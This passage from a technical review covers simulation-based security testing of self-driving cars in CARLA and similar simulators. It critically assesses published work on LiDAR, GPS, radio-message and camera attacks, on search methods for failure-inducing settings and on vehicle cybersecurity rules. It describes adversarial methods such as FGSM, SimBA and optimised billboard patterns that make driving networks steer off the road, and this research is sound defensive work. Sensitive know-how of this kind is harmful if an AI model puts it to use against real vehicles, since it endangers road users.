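The method also suits network intrusions better than sensor attacks. An intruder has to compromise one system after another, so most of the test consists of following that path. An attacker who spoofs a LiDAR from the roadside reaches the sensor in one step, and the outcome then depends on factors that an attack tree does not contain, such as the car's speed, the distance to the false obstacle and the traffic behind the car.

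### Deriving cases from the accident

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from the accident and work backwards, looking for dangerous interactions between components even when none has failed. This suits the analysis of sensor attacks, because a LiDAR that records a false echo may be working as designed.

Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, applied STPA to a car that brakes automatically in an emergency, using radar, cameras and LiDAR. They proceeded in four steps:

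1. They defined five safety constraints. One says that the car must brake within a set time when the nearest object ahead is within a set distance.
2. For each command in the system, they asked how it could break a constraint. A command can be dangerous because the system gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for the wrong length of time. This produced 21 unsafe control actions, 14 of them related to emergency braking.
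3. They searched for causes with the help of hint words such as "missing feedback" and arrived at 15 hazard scenarios.
4. They collected published sensor attacks, sorted them into 11 types by their effect and matched them to the hazard scenarios. The result was 102 attack scenarios.

At this stage, an attack scenario doesn't yet specify a street or a speed. Shimizu and colleagues took these from the emergency-braking tests of Euro NCAP and JNCAP, the European and Japanese programmes that rate new cars for safety, which gave them 278 variants. Combining every attack scenario with every variant would produce 28,356 test cases, even without varying attack strength, although some combinations would make no sense.

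The simulator is built with Simulink, a tool for modelling control systems, and Unreal Engine. To check the braking constraint, the simulator calculates the correct braking command from the true positions of all objects and compares it with the command the car derives from its sensors. This detects a wrong decision even if it doesn't cause a collision.

Shimizu and colleagues demonstrated one attack, radar jamming, in one traffic situation, where a pedestrian steps out from behind parked vehicles into the path of a car driving at 25 kilometres per hour. They also simplified the criterion to whether the car hit the pedestrian. With the radar alone, stronger or closer jamming caused more crashes. They take this as proof that the simulation is valid, but a fairly crude model would show the same trend. In one setting where the car crashed using the radar alone, adding the camera's detections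 let it stop in time.

The tests also varied the rule the tracker uses to confirm an object. A tracker that required two detections in two sensing periods led to fewer crashes than one that required nine in twelve, but it sometimes braked too early. The slower rule adds to the delay when jamming has already held up the first detection. It would probably work better against a false obstacle, because one that lasts only a few scans would never reach nine detections. A designer who tunes this rule using only jamming tests could therefore make the car easier to spoof.

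STPA can easily represent a false obstacle as a brake command given when the road is clear. But Shimizu and colleagues collected only blinding attacks on LiDAR, so their 102 scenarios apparently do not include a false LiDAR object. The list of attacks still depends on what the analysts have read, even when the search for hazards is systematic.

### Software that runs the cases

Running a finished record requires software that starts the simulator, applies the attack at the right moment and saves the results. Marksteiner and Ma outlined such a system in *Approaching the Automation of Cyber Security Testing of Connected Vehicles* (2019). It has a central program that manages the tests, a collection of known threats and an interface to the car. Several groups have since built similar frameworks around CARLA.

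In 2022, Lauinger, Finkenzeller and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published *Attack Data Generation Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors*. Their generator produces data for developing intrusion detectors, programs that raise an alarm when they detect an attack. It takes data from CARLA, from recordings of real cars or from a virtual computer network, and injects, modifies or removes values. Users control it through a web interface, and a database stores each scenario so that others can repeat it.

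Its three demonstrations used different kinds of data. In CARLA, shifting the satellite position by half a metre in longitude and two metres in latitude made the car leave its route. In the virtual network, a flood of messages raised the number of packets per interval to 197, above the alarm threshold of 128. Lauinger and colleagues also blurred or blacked out camera images recorded by a real car, and report that a detector classified 95.45 percent of the frames correctly in the blurring test and 92.42 percent in the blacking-out test. Each image test had only 66 frames and involved no driving, and the published counts match these percentages only if the columns for true and false negatives are the wrong way round.

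*Simutack* (Finkenzeller, Mathur and colleagues, 2023), by largely the same team, focuses more on the car's reaction. It combines CARLA with SUMO, which simulates traffic, and OMNeT++, which simulates radio messages between vehicles. An attack layer between the simulated sensors and the driving software alters the sensor data. A simple autopilot then steers and accelerates using the altered data, which makes the test closed-loop.

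They demonstrated three attacks:

- When the satellite position stopped updating, the car missed a curve and hit a wall.
- When a light blinded the camera, the software overlooked a speed-limit sign and the car kept its higher speed.
- In a column of three cars, the middle one falsified a message about a lane change, and the last car drove into a roadblock.

For the blinding attack, Finkenzeller and colleagues describe how to calculate where the light appears in each frame, instead of turning the whole image white. The light then stays in one place on the street while the car moves.

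The three demonstrations show that the attacks reach the driving software, but they show little about better-designed cars, because the autopilot apparently had no other source for its position or the speed limit. Finkenzeller and colleagues also argue that their data are trustworthy because CARLA is well established. But a simulator's popularity is weak evidence that it is realistic, and CARLA's reputation doesn't cover the attack layer, which they added themselves.

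Simutack has no LiDAR attacks, a gap that the EU-funded GuardAI project set out to fill. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) also connects CARLA and SUMO, and uses Artery, an extension of OMNeT++, for radio messages. One configuration file sets the weather, traffic, sensors and attack. Artery provides the clock for all three simulators, and driving software can receive the data through ROS 2.

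Their framework can move, remove or add LiDAR points. To test this, they recorded 3,000 point clouds, or five minutes of driving, in CARLA's Town06 and gave the altered versions to SECOND, a neural network that detects objects in LiDAR data. They measured how much of its normal accuracy remained:

| Change to each point cloud | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|
| Every point moved by up to 1 cm | 98.8 percent |
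| Every point moved by up to 10 cm | 73.2 percent |
| 1 percent of the points removed | 91.8 percent |
| 300 points added | 78.5 percent |

The averages can hide serious errors. Removing 1 percent of the points lowered the detector's overall accuracy by only about 8 percent, but in one published example it made the detector miss an object completely. However, the attacks use the detector's own internal calculations to choose the most damaging change to each scan, an extreme form of perfect manipulation. The test was also open-loop.

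None of the three groups demonstrated the case in the record above, in which a false LiDAR object appears in front of a car and the car reacts to it. The GuardAI framework has most of the parts for this test, but the tester would still have to connect driving software and write the pass criterion.

### What the rules require

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets vehicle rules that many countries apply, including the EU's members and the United Kingdom. Its *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a carmaker to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved. The carmaker must also perform "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures and document the tests and their results, but the regulation doesn't specify how many tests are sufficient. The approval authority tests a sample of the measures on an actual vehicle,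 focusing on high risks, and must refuse approval if the carmaker's testing was inadequate. A carmaker may be able to use simulation in its own testing, subject to separate rules on the credibility of virtual tests, but simulation can't replace the authority's test of a vehicle.

The regulation mentions sensor attacks only briefly. Its list of threats that every carmaker must consider includes "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which would cover the false obstacle. The countermeasure listed for this threat is security controls for systems with remote access. That makes sense for a wireless key but hardly for a LiDAR, which has to accept light from outside, so in such cases the carmaker has to find another suitable countermeasure. For falsified driving data, the suggested countermeasure is to compare different sources of information, which is similar to sensor fusion.

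The current version of the regulation has been in force since 10 January 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) describes a proposal from May for a further supplement on which authority issues a carmaker's security certificate. It also reports that in September 2026 the responsible working group was still reviewing amendments on vehicles built in several stages, approval authorities and the separate approval of components. These proposals would not specify how to test a camera or a LiDAR.

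Many companies follow ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, to meet the regulation. According to ISO (2021), the standard is not legally mandatory and does not prescribe particular technical solutions. Companies that follow it verify that a design meets its security requirements, then validate that the security goals hold in the vehicle as a whole. Packt's *Validation testing* explains that validation is usually done through penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. A supplier can also check the goals for its component in an environment that imitates the vehicle, and a simulator could help with this.

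The current edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is still the first, from August 2021. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on the second edition to begin in 2026 and take at least three years, so it is unlikely to appear before 2029. The second edition will absorb a technical report on verification and validation, which HORIBA MIRA expected to come out in early 2026 (*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, 2025). A companion document defines assurance levels, which determine how thorough the security work on each goal must be.

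### How quickly the runs multiply

Suppose a tester wants to cover the obvious variations of a record like the one above. A modest plan might include six attacks, each at five strengths, with four start times and three durations, on eight routes and in four kinds of weather. With 30 repeats of each combination, the number of runs is

6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 30 = 345,600

At two minutes per run, one machine would need 480 days. The 960 golden runs take only 32 hours, because the tester needs just one for each route, weather and repeat. Each additional variable multiplies the total. Placing the false obstacle at five distances would raise it to 2,400 days if the other attacks also needed a setting with five values.

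Twenty machines would finish the original plan in 24 days. Cutting the repeats from 30 to three would save 90 percent of the time, but three runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of 63 percent. Carmakers also can't run such a plan just once. As Marksteiner and Priller point out, security testing has to continue for as long as new threats appear, and cars now receive frequent software updates. One machine would take 480 days to finish the plan, and by then the software it tested would probably no longer be in use.

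Combinatorial testing, which Marksteiner and colleagues recommend, shortens the plan by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Each attack then occurs at least once on every route, each strength at least once in every kind of weather, and so on. This takes at least 48 cases, because there are 48 pairs of attack and route. With 30 repeats of each, 48 cases take two days. But the tests could easily miss a failure that requires a particular combination of strength, start time and route. To find such failures without running the whole plan, testers use automated search, which chooses the next run based on the results of earlier ones.

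## Searching for the attack settings that make the car fail

An automated search scores each run by how dangerous its outcome was and looks for the highest score. As a formula, the task is to

find s in S and a in A that maximise D(s, a)

Here s is the scene, with its route, traffic and weather, and a is the attack, with its strength, position and timing. S contains the conditions in which the car should be able to drive, and A contains everything the threat model allows the attacker to do. The danger score D depends on how the driving software reacts, so the tester usually has to run the simulation to find it.

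The golden run must also pass, or the search will collect scenes in which the car crashes even without the attack. In *LAST-V2X*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this condition in a search for failures caused by faulty radio messages from traffic lights and other vehicles. They counted a failure only if the car that received the faulty messages failed and an identical car with correct information did not. In 60 of their 112 CARLA scenes, the car made at least one decision while its information was wrong, but only one of those 60 was a failure caused by the messages.

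### How the score and the limits steer the result

The simplest danger score is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a passed one. It gives the search nothing to follow before the first failure, because a near miss scores the same as an uneventful trip. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate a margin m that shrinks as a run gets closer to failure, and choose the starting point for the next variation with the weight

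weight = 1 / (0.5 + m)

The search is then three times as likely to continue from a run with a margin of 0 as from one with a margin of 1.

The choice of score also determines which failures a search finds. For a false LiDAR obstacle, scoring deceleration leads to attacks that make the car brake hard, while scoring lost time leads to attacks that leave it stuck in its lane. Researchers often add several kinds of failure into one score. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes a search for painted road patterns that push a car off course in CARLA. One of its two measures is the distance between the car's paths with and without the pattern. The other adds up penalties from a CARLA driving competition, such as 2 points for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle and 9 for hitting a pedestrian, so five lane violations score higher than hitting a pedestrian.

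Realistic limits on the attacker matter just as much. If the allowed settings include 100,000 false points per scan, the search will probably use them, and the resulting crash will be weak evidence about any real device. Setting realistic limits requires measurements. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of how mirrors can deceive LiDAR, uses physical tests to model the probability that a mirror produces a false reading and the number of points in that reading. Its simulated attacks in CARLA follow this model.

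### Grid, random, surrogate and evolutionary search

Grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced settings. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor et al., 2019) used it to place painted lines on CARLA's roads. A single line took about 375 runs. The paper estimated that two parallel lines would need 1,440 runs and two independent lines 12,960, or around 45 days for one scene, and judged this impractical. A coarser grid is faster but misses any attack that works only at settings between its points.

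With random sampling, the tester can stop at any time, and every run tries a new value of every setting. But neither method uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next settings.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier runs to choose which settings to try next. After a few runs, it fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the score of untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is. It then runs a setting that looks dangerous or has a very uncertain prediction, and updates the surrogate with the result. Boloor and colleagues found that this beat both grid and random search in all three cases they compared. *D4+* (2025), which studies hostile driving manoeuvres in CARLA, also uses cross-entropy search, which draws settings from a probability distribution and gradually shifts it towards those that scored highest.

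Surrogates work best when similar settings produce similar scores. If a tracker ignores a false obstacle for four scans and accepts it on the fifth, the score jumps suddenly, and a smooth surrogate can miss the jump. Adding different kinds of failure into one score is also a problem, because the tester must decide how many lane violations equal a collision. SAMOTA, a tool that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe, avoids this by combining surrogates with many-objective search, which optimizes for several goals at once.

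Near misses can also guide the search. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) predict where the car could be moments later, pick out the runs that nearly went wrong and try small variations of them. In CARLA, this method found 128.7 percent more failures than a random approach and was 2.49 times as fast.

Evolutionary search keeps a group of test cases, swaps parts between them, makes random changes and builds the next generation mainly from the highest scorers. It can get stuck on one kind of failure. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, with 1,600 simulations per search on a straight road. AV-Fuzzer, which scores a run by how close the vehicles come to colliding, found an average of 302 collisions but only five types, because test cases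 derived from its first near misses had replaced all the others.

Chen and colleagues first search for situations in which two vehicles would reach the same spot within three seconds of each other, then try to turn these into collisions. They found 310 collisions of 11 types this way, compared with 197 of seven types when they left out the first stage. They changed only the behaviour of other vehicles, but a search for sensor attacks could also miss types of failure and repeatedly report the same badly timed false obstacle.

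### ANTI-CARLA

Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *ANTI-CARLA*, combined a search with a language for describing test conditions. In this language, a scene consists of entities such as weather and traffic, each with properties such as rain, and each property has a name and a data type. The tester doesn't write in the language directly but fills in three files:

- The scene file sets the town, the route, the infractions to record and a range for each condition, such as 0 to 100 for rain. It also limits how quickly conditions may change.
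- The agent file lists the driving agent, its sensors and their positions.
- The sampler file selects the search method.

An interpreter draws a value for each variable condition, uses defaults for the others and generates the files that run CARLA. The danger score is a weighted sum of infractions, with weights from the CARLA competition.

Three of the samplers ignore earlier results: random search, grid search and the Halton sequence, which spreads its samples evenly. Two others use earlier results to choose which settings to try next. Random neighbourhood search draws settings at random until one scores high, then tries settings close to it. Guided Bayesian optimisation is the method described above, restricted to settings that satisfy the tester's constraints. Ramakrishna and colleagues published results only for random search and random neighbourhood search.

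They tested Learning by Cheating, a camera-based driving agent that had scored 100 percent on CARLA's original benchmark. For each town and sampler, they ran 100 scenes of 30 to 60 seconds, varying cloud, rain, time of day and traffic. A scene counted as failed if the car collided, committed another infraction or did not finish its route. The last column is calculated from the published times.

| Town | Sampler | Failed scenes | Scenes with collisions | Total time | Failures per hour |
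|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town03 | Random | 17 | 9 | 325 minutes | 3.1 |
| Town03 | Neighbourhood | 27 | 13 | 384 minutes | 4.2 |
| Town05 | Random | 13 | 7 | 140 minutes | 5.6 |
| Town05 | Neighbourhood | 21 | 10 | 176 minutes | 7.2 |

Neighbourhood search found about 60 percent more failures per 100 scenes, but only about 30 percent more per hour. With so few scenes, the difference in either town could be due to chance, although neighbourhood search did better in both.

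Most of the failures the search found occurred at dusk and in heavy rain. Ramakrishna and colleagues think these clusters help diagnose the agent. They probably do, but a method that samples around earlier failures will produce clusters anyway. In Town03, where the route includes a tunnel, the failures also involved seven red lights and five stop signs.

They also ran Transfuser, an agent that combines camera and LiDAR data, on the 100 random scenes from Town05. It failed 23 times, against 13 for Learning by Cheating, mostly because it ran out of time. But it had significantly fewer collisions and infractions, so which agent ranks higher depends on how much a stalled car counts relative to a collision or an infraction.

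Ramakrishna and colleagues say ANTI-CARLA can also test sensor faults, such as a covered camera, but their published runs include none. A tester could add an attack's strength and start time to the scene file and search over them in the same way.

### DeepManeuver and the moving car

These searches work when there are only a few settings, but not when every coloured square on a billboard is a separate setting. For such patterns, researchers use the neural network's calculations to work out how changing the image would alter the steering. *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving* reports that a method of this kind needed far fewer simulated drives than Bayesian optimisation. The method assumes the attacker has a full copy of the network.

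*DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) explains why a billboard pattern designed for a single image does little to a moving car. The steering can turn only so far between two frames, and the car processes dozens of new images per second, so it soon corrects the mistake. Designing the pattern for all the images from a recorded drive helps, but once the pattern works, the car leaves the recorded path and sees the billboard from places that the design did not take into account.

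DeepManeuver solves this by alternating between designing the pattern and simulating the drive. It adjusts the pattern for the car's current position, runs the simulator for one step and adds the new image to those used in the design. Each adjustment must preserve the pattern's effect on the earlier images, because otherwise the car would not have reached its current position. The process stops when the car is about to leave the road or has passed the billboard. The result is a single fixed pattern, which von Stein and colleagues then tested in new runs.

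The researchers used the BeamNG simulator and a version of the steering network DAVE-2. For comparison, they rebuilt DeepBillboard, an earlier method that designs its pattern from a recorded drive, and improved it by using a second recording and adding random noise to the images. They generated 50 billboards per setting with each method and tested each billboard in ten runs. The table gives the share of runs with 10-by-10-square patterns in which the car crashed or left the road.

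| Road and intended direction | DeepBillboard | Improved DeepBillboard | DeepManeuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, to the left | 0.0 percent | 5.8 percent | 30.4 percent |
| Straight, to the right | 99.4 percent | 99.6 percent | 99.8 percent |
| Right-hand curve, to the left | 8.8 percent | 12.9 percent | 10.8 percent |
| Right-hand curve, to the right | 15.0 percent | 79.0 percent | 94.2 percent |
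| Left-hand curve, to the left | 0.0 percent | 0.0 percent | 1.4 percent |
| Left-hand curve, to the right | 8.2 percent | 8.0 percent | 31.2 percent |

Across these and two other pattern resolutions, DeepManeuver's average success rate was 47 percent and DeepBillboard's was 26 percent, a difference of 20.7 percentage points. The improved DeepBillboard reached 38 percent, so alternating design with simulation accounts for at most 8.6 of those points. Alternating also takes longer, and in one setting it increased the time to design a billboard from 53 seconds to 405.

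DeepManeuver can also aim to steer the car through a sequence of positions. The car hit the billboard in nearly every run and cut a corner as intended in 68.4 percent. It changed lanes within one metre of the target positions in just over half of the runs, and within two metres in over 85 percent.

Whether the attack pushed the car left or right often mattered more than the method. Von Stein and colleagues suspect this came from the training data, since the training track had five right-hand curves and only one to the left. They expect all three methods to do worse against a better network. They also pasted the pattern into the camera image instead of rendering it in the scene, so sunlight and reflections could not weaken it. Wong and colleagues did place their patches in the scene, but even they computed each one from images collected on earlier drives.

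### Covering every kind of situation with VIVAS

A search that concentrates on failures can leave whole classes of traffic situation untested. Coverage-guided generation starts from a list of situations and tries to run each at least once. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta applied this idea to CARLA with a tool first developed for space missions.

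VIVAS derives its scenarios from a symbolic model, a simplified description of the traffic in logical formulas. In the model, the tested car is in the middle of three lanes with two other cars around it, and time advances in one-second steps. Eight cells surround the tested car. A scenario specifies which cells the other two cars occupy at one moment and at a later one, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 possibilities. Goyal and colleagues selected 144, partly by leaving out symmetrical cases.

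For each scenario, VIVAS gives a model checker the statement that the scenario can never happen. A model checker is a program that tests statements about a logical model. If the statement is false, the checker returns a counterexample, a series of movements that makes the scenario happen. VIVAS translates these movements into commands for the two other cars in CARLA, while the driving agent controls the tested car.

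Running the 144 scenarios in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions gave 1,728 runs for each of four driving agents. In the table, "crashes" means collisions with a car in front.

| Agent | Crashes | Destination not reached | Runs that produced the planned scenario | Scenarios covered, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 | 90 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 228 | 230 | 610 | 86 |
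| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 | 64 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 | 35 |

TCP had by far the fewest crashes, but this was because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane. It failed to reach its destination in 59 percent of runs.

Even with Interfuser, fewer than half of the runs produced the planned scenario. In the model, the tested car cruises at a constant speed, but the real agents' cruising speeds vary by up to one metre per second, so the other cars often ended up in the wrong cell. As a result, 172 of Interfuser's 253 crashes happened in runs that had departed from the plan. These crashes are still failures, but they don't count towards coverage.

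Goyal and colleagues varied only traffic and weather. To include an attack, a tester could add a variable to the model, such as whether a false obstacle is present while another car cuts in. They point out that CARLA's weather affects only the camera images, not the other sensors or the cars' grip on the road. ANTI-CARLA recommends adding a LiDAR because rain disturbs it less than a camera, but in CARLA a LiDAR would appear completely immune to rain.

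### Test cases written by language models

Language models can turn a written description into a test script. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews their use in each phase of testing. Much of this work concerns traffic situations. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) had a model write CARLA scripts from the results of a hazard analysis. They report that 94.2 percent of the scripts had correct syntax and that 127 of 1,024 runs ended in a collision.

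Chandra Shekar and Arab also claim to have covered 100 percent of the parameter space, but this means only that every value of each of the five parameters occurred at least once. Nine well-chosen runs could achieve that. The parameters have 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can cover at most 6.8 percent of them. They suggest that late detection by the sensors explains some late braking in rain and darkness, but they tested CARLA's autopilot, which doesn't use sensor data to drive.

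Other tools generate sensor faults. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a language model that adds sensor and computing faults to existing CARLA scenarios, which the researchers refine using runs on real hardware connected to a simulation. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), a model selects the sensor and the type of fault, such as a delay or a value that stops changing, and an engineer decides when it occurs. The driving software may be unable to distinguish a frozen camera from an attacker replaying old images. But a fault description doesn't specify where an attacker stands or what the attacker's equipment can do.

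LAST-V2X combines a language model with a search. Of 50 written test descriptions with faulty radio messages, seven produced a failure at the first attempt. A search over settings such as timing and speed found failures in 23 more. Separately, the language model rewrote the descriptions that had failed to produce a failure at first, and eight of them then did. The search had missed two of those eight, which brought the total to 32. In one case, a traffic-light message had frozen only after the car had decided to stop, so the model changed the description to have the message already frozen when the car made that decision. Wu and colleagues ran the search on a simplified simulator instead of CARLA, and used GPT-4o, now an old model. None of these tools writes camera or LiDAR attacks.

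### Failures without a failure rate

The share of failed runs in a search is not a failure rate. In ANTI-CARLA, the same agent in the same town failed in 17 percent of scenes with one sampler and 27 percent with another. Even the lower figure isn't the probability of a failure on the road, because random sampling makes a cloudburst as likely as a dry day. For weather and traffic, a tester can correct this by giving each run the weight

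weight = how often the conditions occur in reality / how often the search chose them

Attack settings have no natural frequency, because the attacker chooses them. But the tester can take an attack that the search found, run it unchanged in randomly drawn scenes, and measure how often the car fails in that mix of scenes.

A search that finds no failure does not prove that the car is safe. Wu and colleagues allowed 120 variations per test description, far more than the 27 or fewer runs that each successful search needed. Even so, the search missed failures in two descriptions, which the language model produced by changing something that the search could not vary.

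Some of the failures a search finds may come from the simulator. Goyal and colleagues observed cars in CARLA braking at up to 15 m/s², roughly one and a half times what ordinary tyres allow on a dry road. A search that controls the car in front may well make it brake this hard, causing a crash that could not happen in reality. A search for LiDAR attacks could also settle on false points that no laser could produce.

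*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes repeating each failed case in two other simulators and treating it as a real defect only if the car fails in all three. This filters out failures caused by one simulator's quirks, but not those caused by errors that all three share.

Simulators can also miss collisions. *ICSFuzz* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a search to investigate this problem. If the score relies on the simulator's collision detector, a missed crash counts as a safe run, and the search may move away from the settings that caused it. Testers can guard against this by checking the recorded positions for overlapping vehicles.

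## Camera attacks: corrupted images, altered objects and misleading light

An automated search can only find failures caused by attacks that the tester has modelled. Camera attacks fall into three classes, depending on whether the attacker changes the finished image, an object in the street or the light that reaches the lens.

| What the attacker changes | How testers represent it in CARLA | Access a real attacker would need |
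|---|---|---|
| Image data | a script that alters the image before the driving agent receives it | the car's internal network or wiring, or equipment near the car that disturbs the camera's electronics |
| Objects in the scene | a new surface texture on a sign, vehicle or piece of clothing | a place in the camera's view |
| Light at the lens | a lamp in the virtual town, or an edited image that imitates its effect | a line of sight to the camera |

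A simulated attack often belongs to a different class from the real attack it represents. For example, sound waves can blur a camera's picture by disturbing the motion sensors in its image stabiliser, but testers simulate this by blurring the finished image.

### Noise, blur and computed disturbances

The crudest way to corrupt an image is to overwrite its pixels at random. Sakhai, Sithu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems*, turned 80 percent of the pixels black or white. This was one of seven scripted attacks they compared in the CARLA 0.9.15 simulator, over more than 160 episodes of about six minutes each. They used one driving agent from the PCLA collection, a version of NEAT that drives with a colour camera and a depth camera, which records the distance to what each pixel shows.

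| Target | Scripted attack | Connected to the driving agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 80 percent of pixels turned black or white | yes |
| Depth camera | false distances in five patches, together at most 2.6 percent of the image | yes |
| Event camera | 60 percent false events | no |
| LiDAR | five false objects 5 to 15 metres ahead, with 100 to 500 points each | no |
| GPS | position wrong by up to 50 metres | yes |
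| Sensor data link | half of the data packets lost | yes |
| Steering | commands shifted by up to 15 degrees | yes |

An event camera records only the pixels whose brightness has just changed. Sakhai and colleagues suggest that it resists attacks better than an ordinary camera in scenes with strong contrasts. But neither the event camera nor the LiDAR supplied data to the driving agent, so false events and false LiDAR objects could not make the car brake or swerve. For these two sensors, the study measured only the corruption of the data.

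Noise in the colour camera did the most visible damage. In some episodes, the car weaved across lanes but still reached its destination. In one, it alternately accelerated and braked fully until it hit a fence. In another, it hit a traffic light, returned to its route and crashed again, even though the defences were active by then. Route completion was above 90 percent without an attack and stayed above 50 percent under attack. Sakhai and colleagues mostly describe individual episodes, so it's unclear how often each attack led to a crash.

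Their defence against the noise is a filter that replaces each black or white pixel with the median of its neighbours. Only one pixel in five was intact, so the filter had few good neighbours to use, and the car still strayed from its route. They also trained a detector on ordinary images to score how unusual an image looks. Ordinary images scored 0.000, noisy ones 0.389 and filtered ones 0.378, so by this measure the filter hardly repaired the picture.

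The detector is less convincing for the event camera. Ordinary event images scored 0.61 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and attacked ones scored about 0.75. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a threshold of about 0.81 would wrongly flag 5 percent of ordinary images and miss more than half of the attacked ones. This is hard to reconcile with the overall claim of more than 95 percent accuracy and fewer than 5 percent false alarms.

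Sakhai and colleagues report that their GPS defence worked completely. However, when the GPS position looks implausible, the defence switches to the car's true position, which is available in the simulator but would not be available to a real car under attack.

The attack settings also differ between versions of the study. The preprint gives each false LiDAR object 100 points and describes the data-link attack as a limit of 20 updates per second. The sensors sent only 10 per second, so that limit would have had no effect. Both versions report more than 160 episodes, and a reader can't tell which settings produced the results.

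Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, measured more systematically how often an image has to be corrupted. They compared three disturbances:

- blur, which imitates the effect of sound on an image stabiliser
- coloured stripes, which imitate electromagnetic interference between the camera's sensor and its processor
- "ghost objects", small changes to the pixels that make detectors report things that are not there

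The attacker can't query or inspect the driving agent's network, but may design the ghost objects using a different network. Two agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, each drove the same 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in CARLA 0.9.10.1. Both also use LiDAR, whose data was left unaltered. The script corrupted either every image, every fourth image or every eleventh image, which is about two per second at 20 images per second.

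The driving score in the table is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser scored 74.2.

| Disturbance | Transfuser: every image | every 4th | every 11th | Interfuser: every image | every 4th | every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
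| Ghost objects, weaker | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Stripes, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| Stripes, medium | 69.9 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 100.0 | 42.0 | 70.0 |
| Stripes, high | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

With blur, driving gets worse as more images are corrupted, as expected. The other rows are erratic. Weak ghost objects in every fourth image reduced Transfuser's score to almost zero, but the same objects in every image gave a score of 23.4. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the result depends on whether a disturbance covers something important. Chance is at least as good an explanation, because each score apparently comes from a single run, and one collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40 percent.

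Three of Interfuser's attacked runs scored higher than its golden run, which had no attack. Interfuser drives cautiously and ran out of time in the golden run, but it finished the route in 16 of 18 attacked runs. Corrupted images are unlikely to have improved its driving, so either the golden run scored low by chance or the disturbances made the agent less cautious. Repeating the golden run would have shown how much the score varies without an attack.

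Very different failures can also produce similar scores. Transfuser scored close to zero both with blur in every image and with strong stripes in every image. With blur, it covered 65 percent of the route, collided 11 times and ran three red lights, which endangers people. With stripes, it travelled about three metres and got stuck, blocking a lane but committing no infraction.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that compares images across three overlapping cameras and two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. It was trained on the same three disturbances, though on a different route, so the test doesn't measure how well it would detect unfamiliar attacks or images designed to evade it. The researchers have not yet connected it to a driving agent, which would need a safe way to respond to the alarm.

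Random noise takes no account of what the driving software looks for. Computed disturbances do, and can therefore be much fainter. Huang, Ellis and Belguith (2025), in *Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA*, tested two well-known methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs a full copy of the neural network and calculates, for each pixel, whether a higher or lower value would increase the network's error:

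altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The value of ε limits how far each pixel may change. SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, needs only the network's output. It tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that make the network less certain.

In city traffic, both methods caused collisions in over 60 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent without an attack. On the motorway, the figure rose from 3 percent to over 95 percent. But Huang and colleagues found that even the most efficient attack would need at least three seconds per image, at least 60 times longer than the 50 milliseconds a car has to process an image and react. In three seconds, a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 83 metres. A simulator can pause while the attacker's computer works. The collision rates therefore apply to an attacker with access to the image stream and a far faster method,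 and are weak evidence of what the tested methods could do to a moving car.

### Altered signs and clothing

An attacker who alters an object doesn't need to compute anything during the drive, because the pattern is already in the street when the car arrives. Romano Martinez and colleagues, for example, camouflaged stop signs by editing the sign's texture by hand. They were inspired by five patterns from earlier publications and did not optimise the patterns for their own car's detector. That detector recognised the normal sign with a score of 75 percent. All five patterns lowered the score, and the driving tests used the one that lowered it most.

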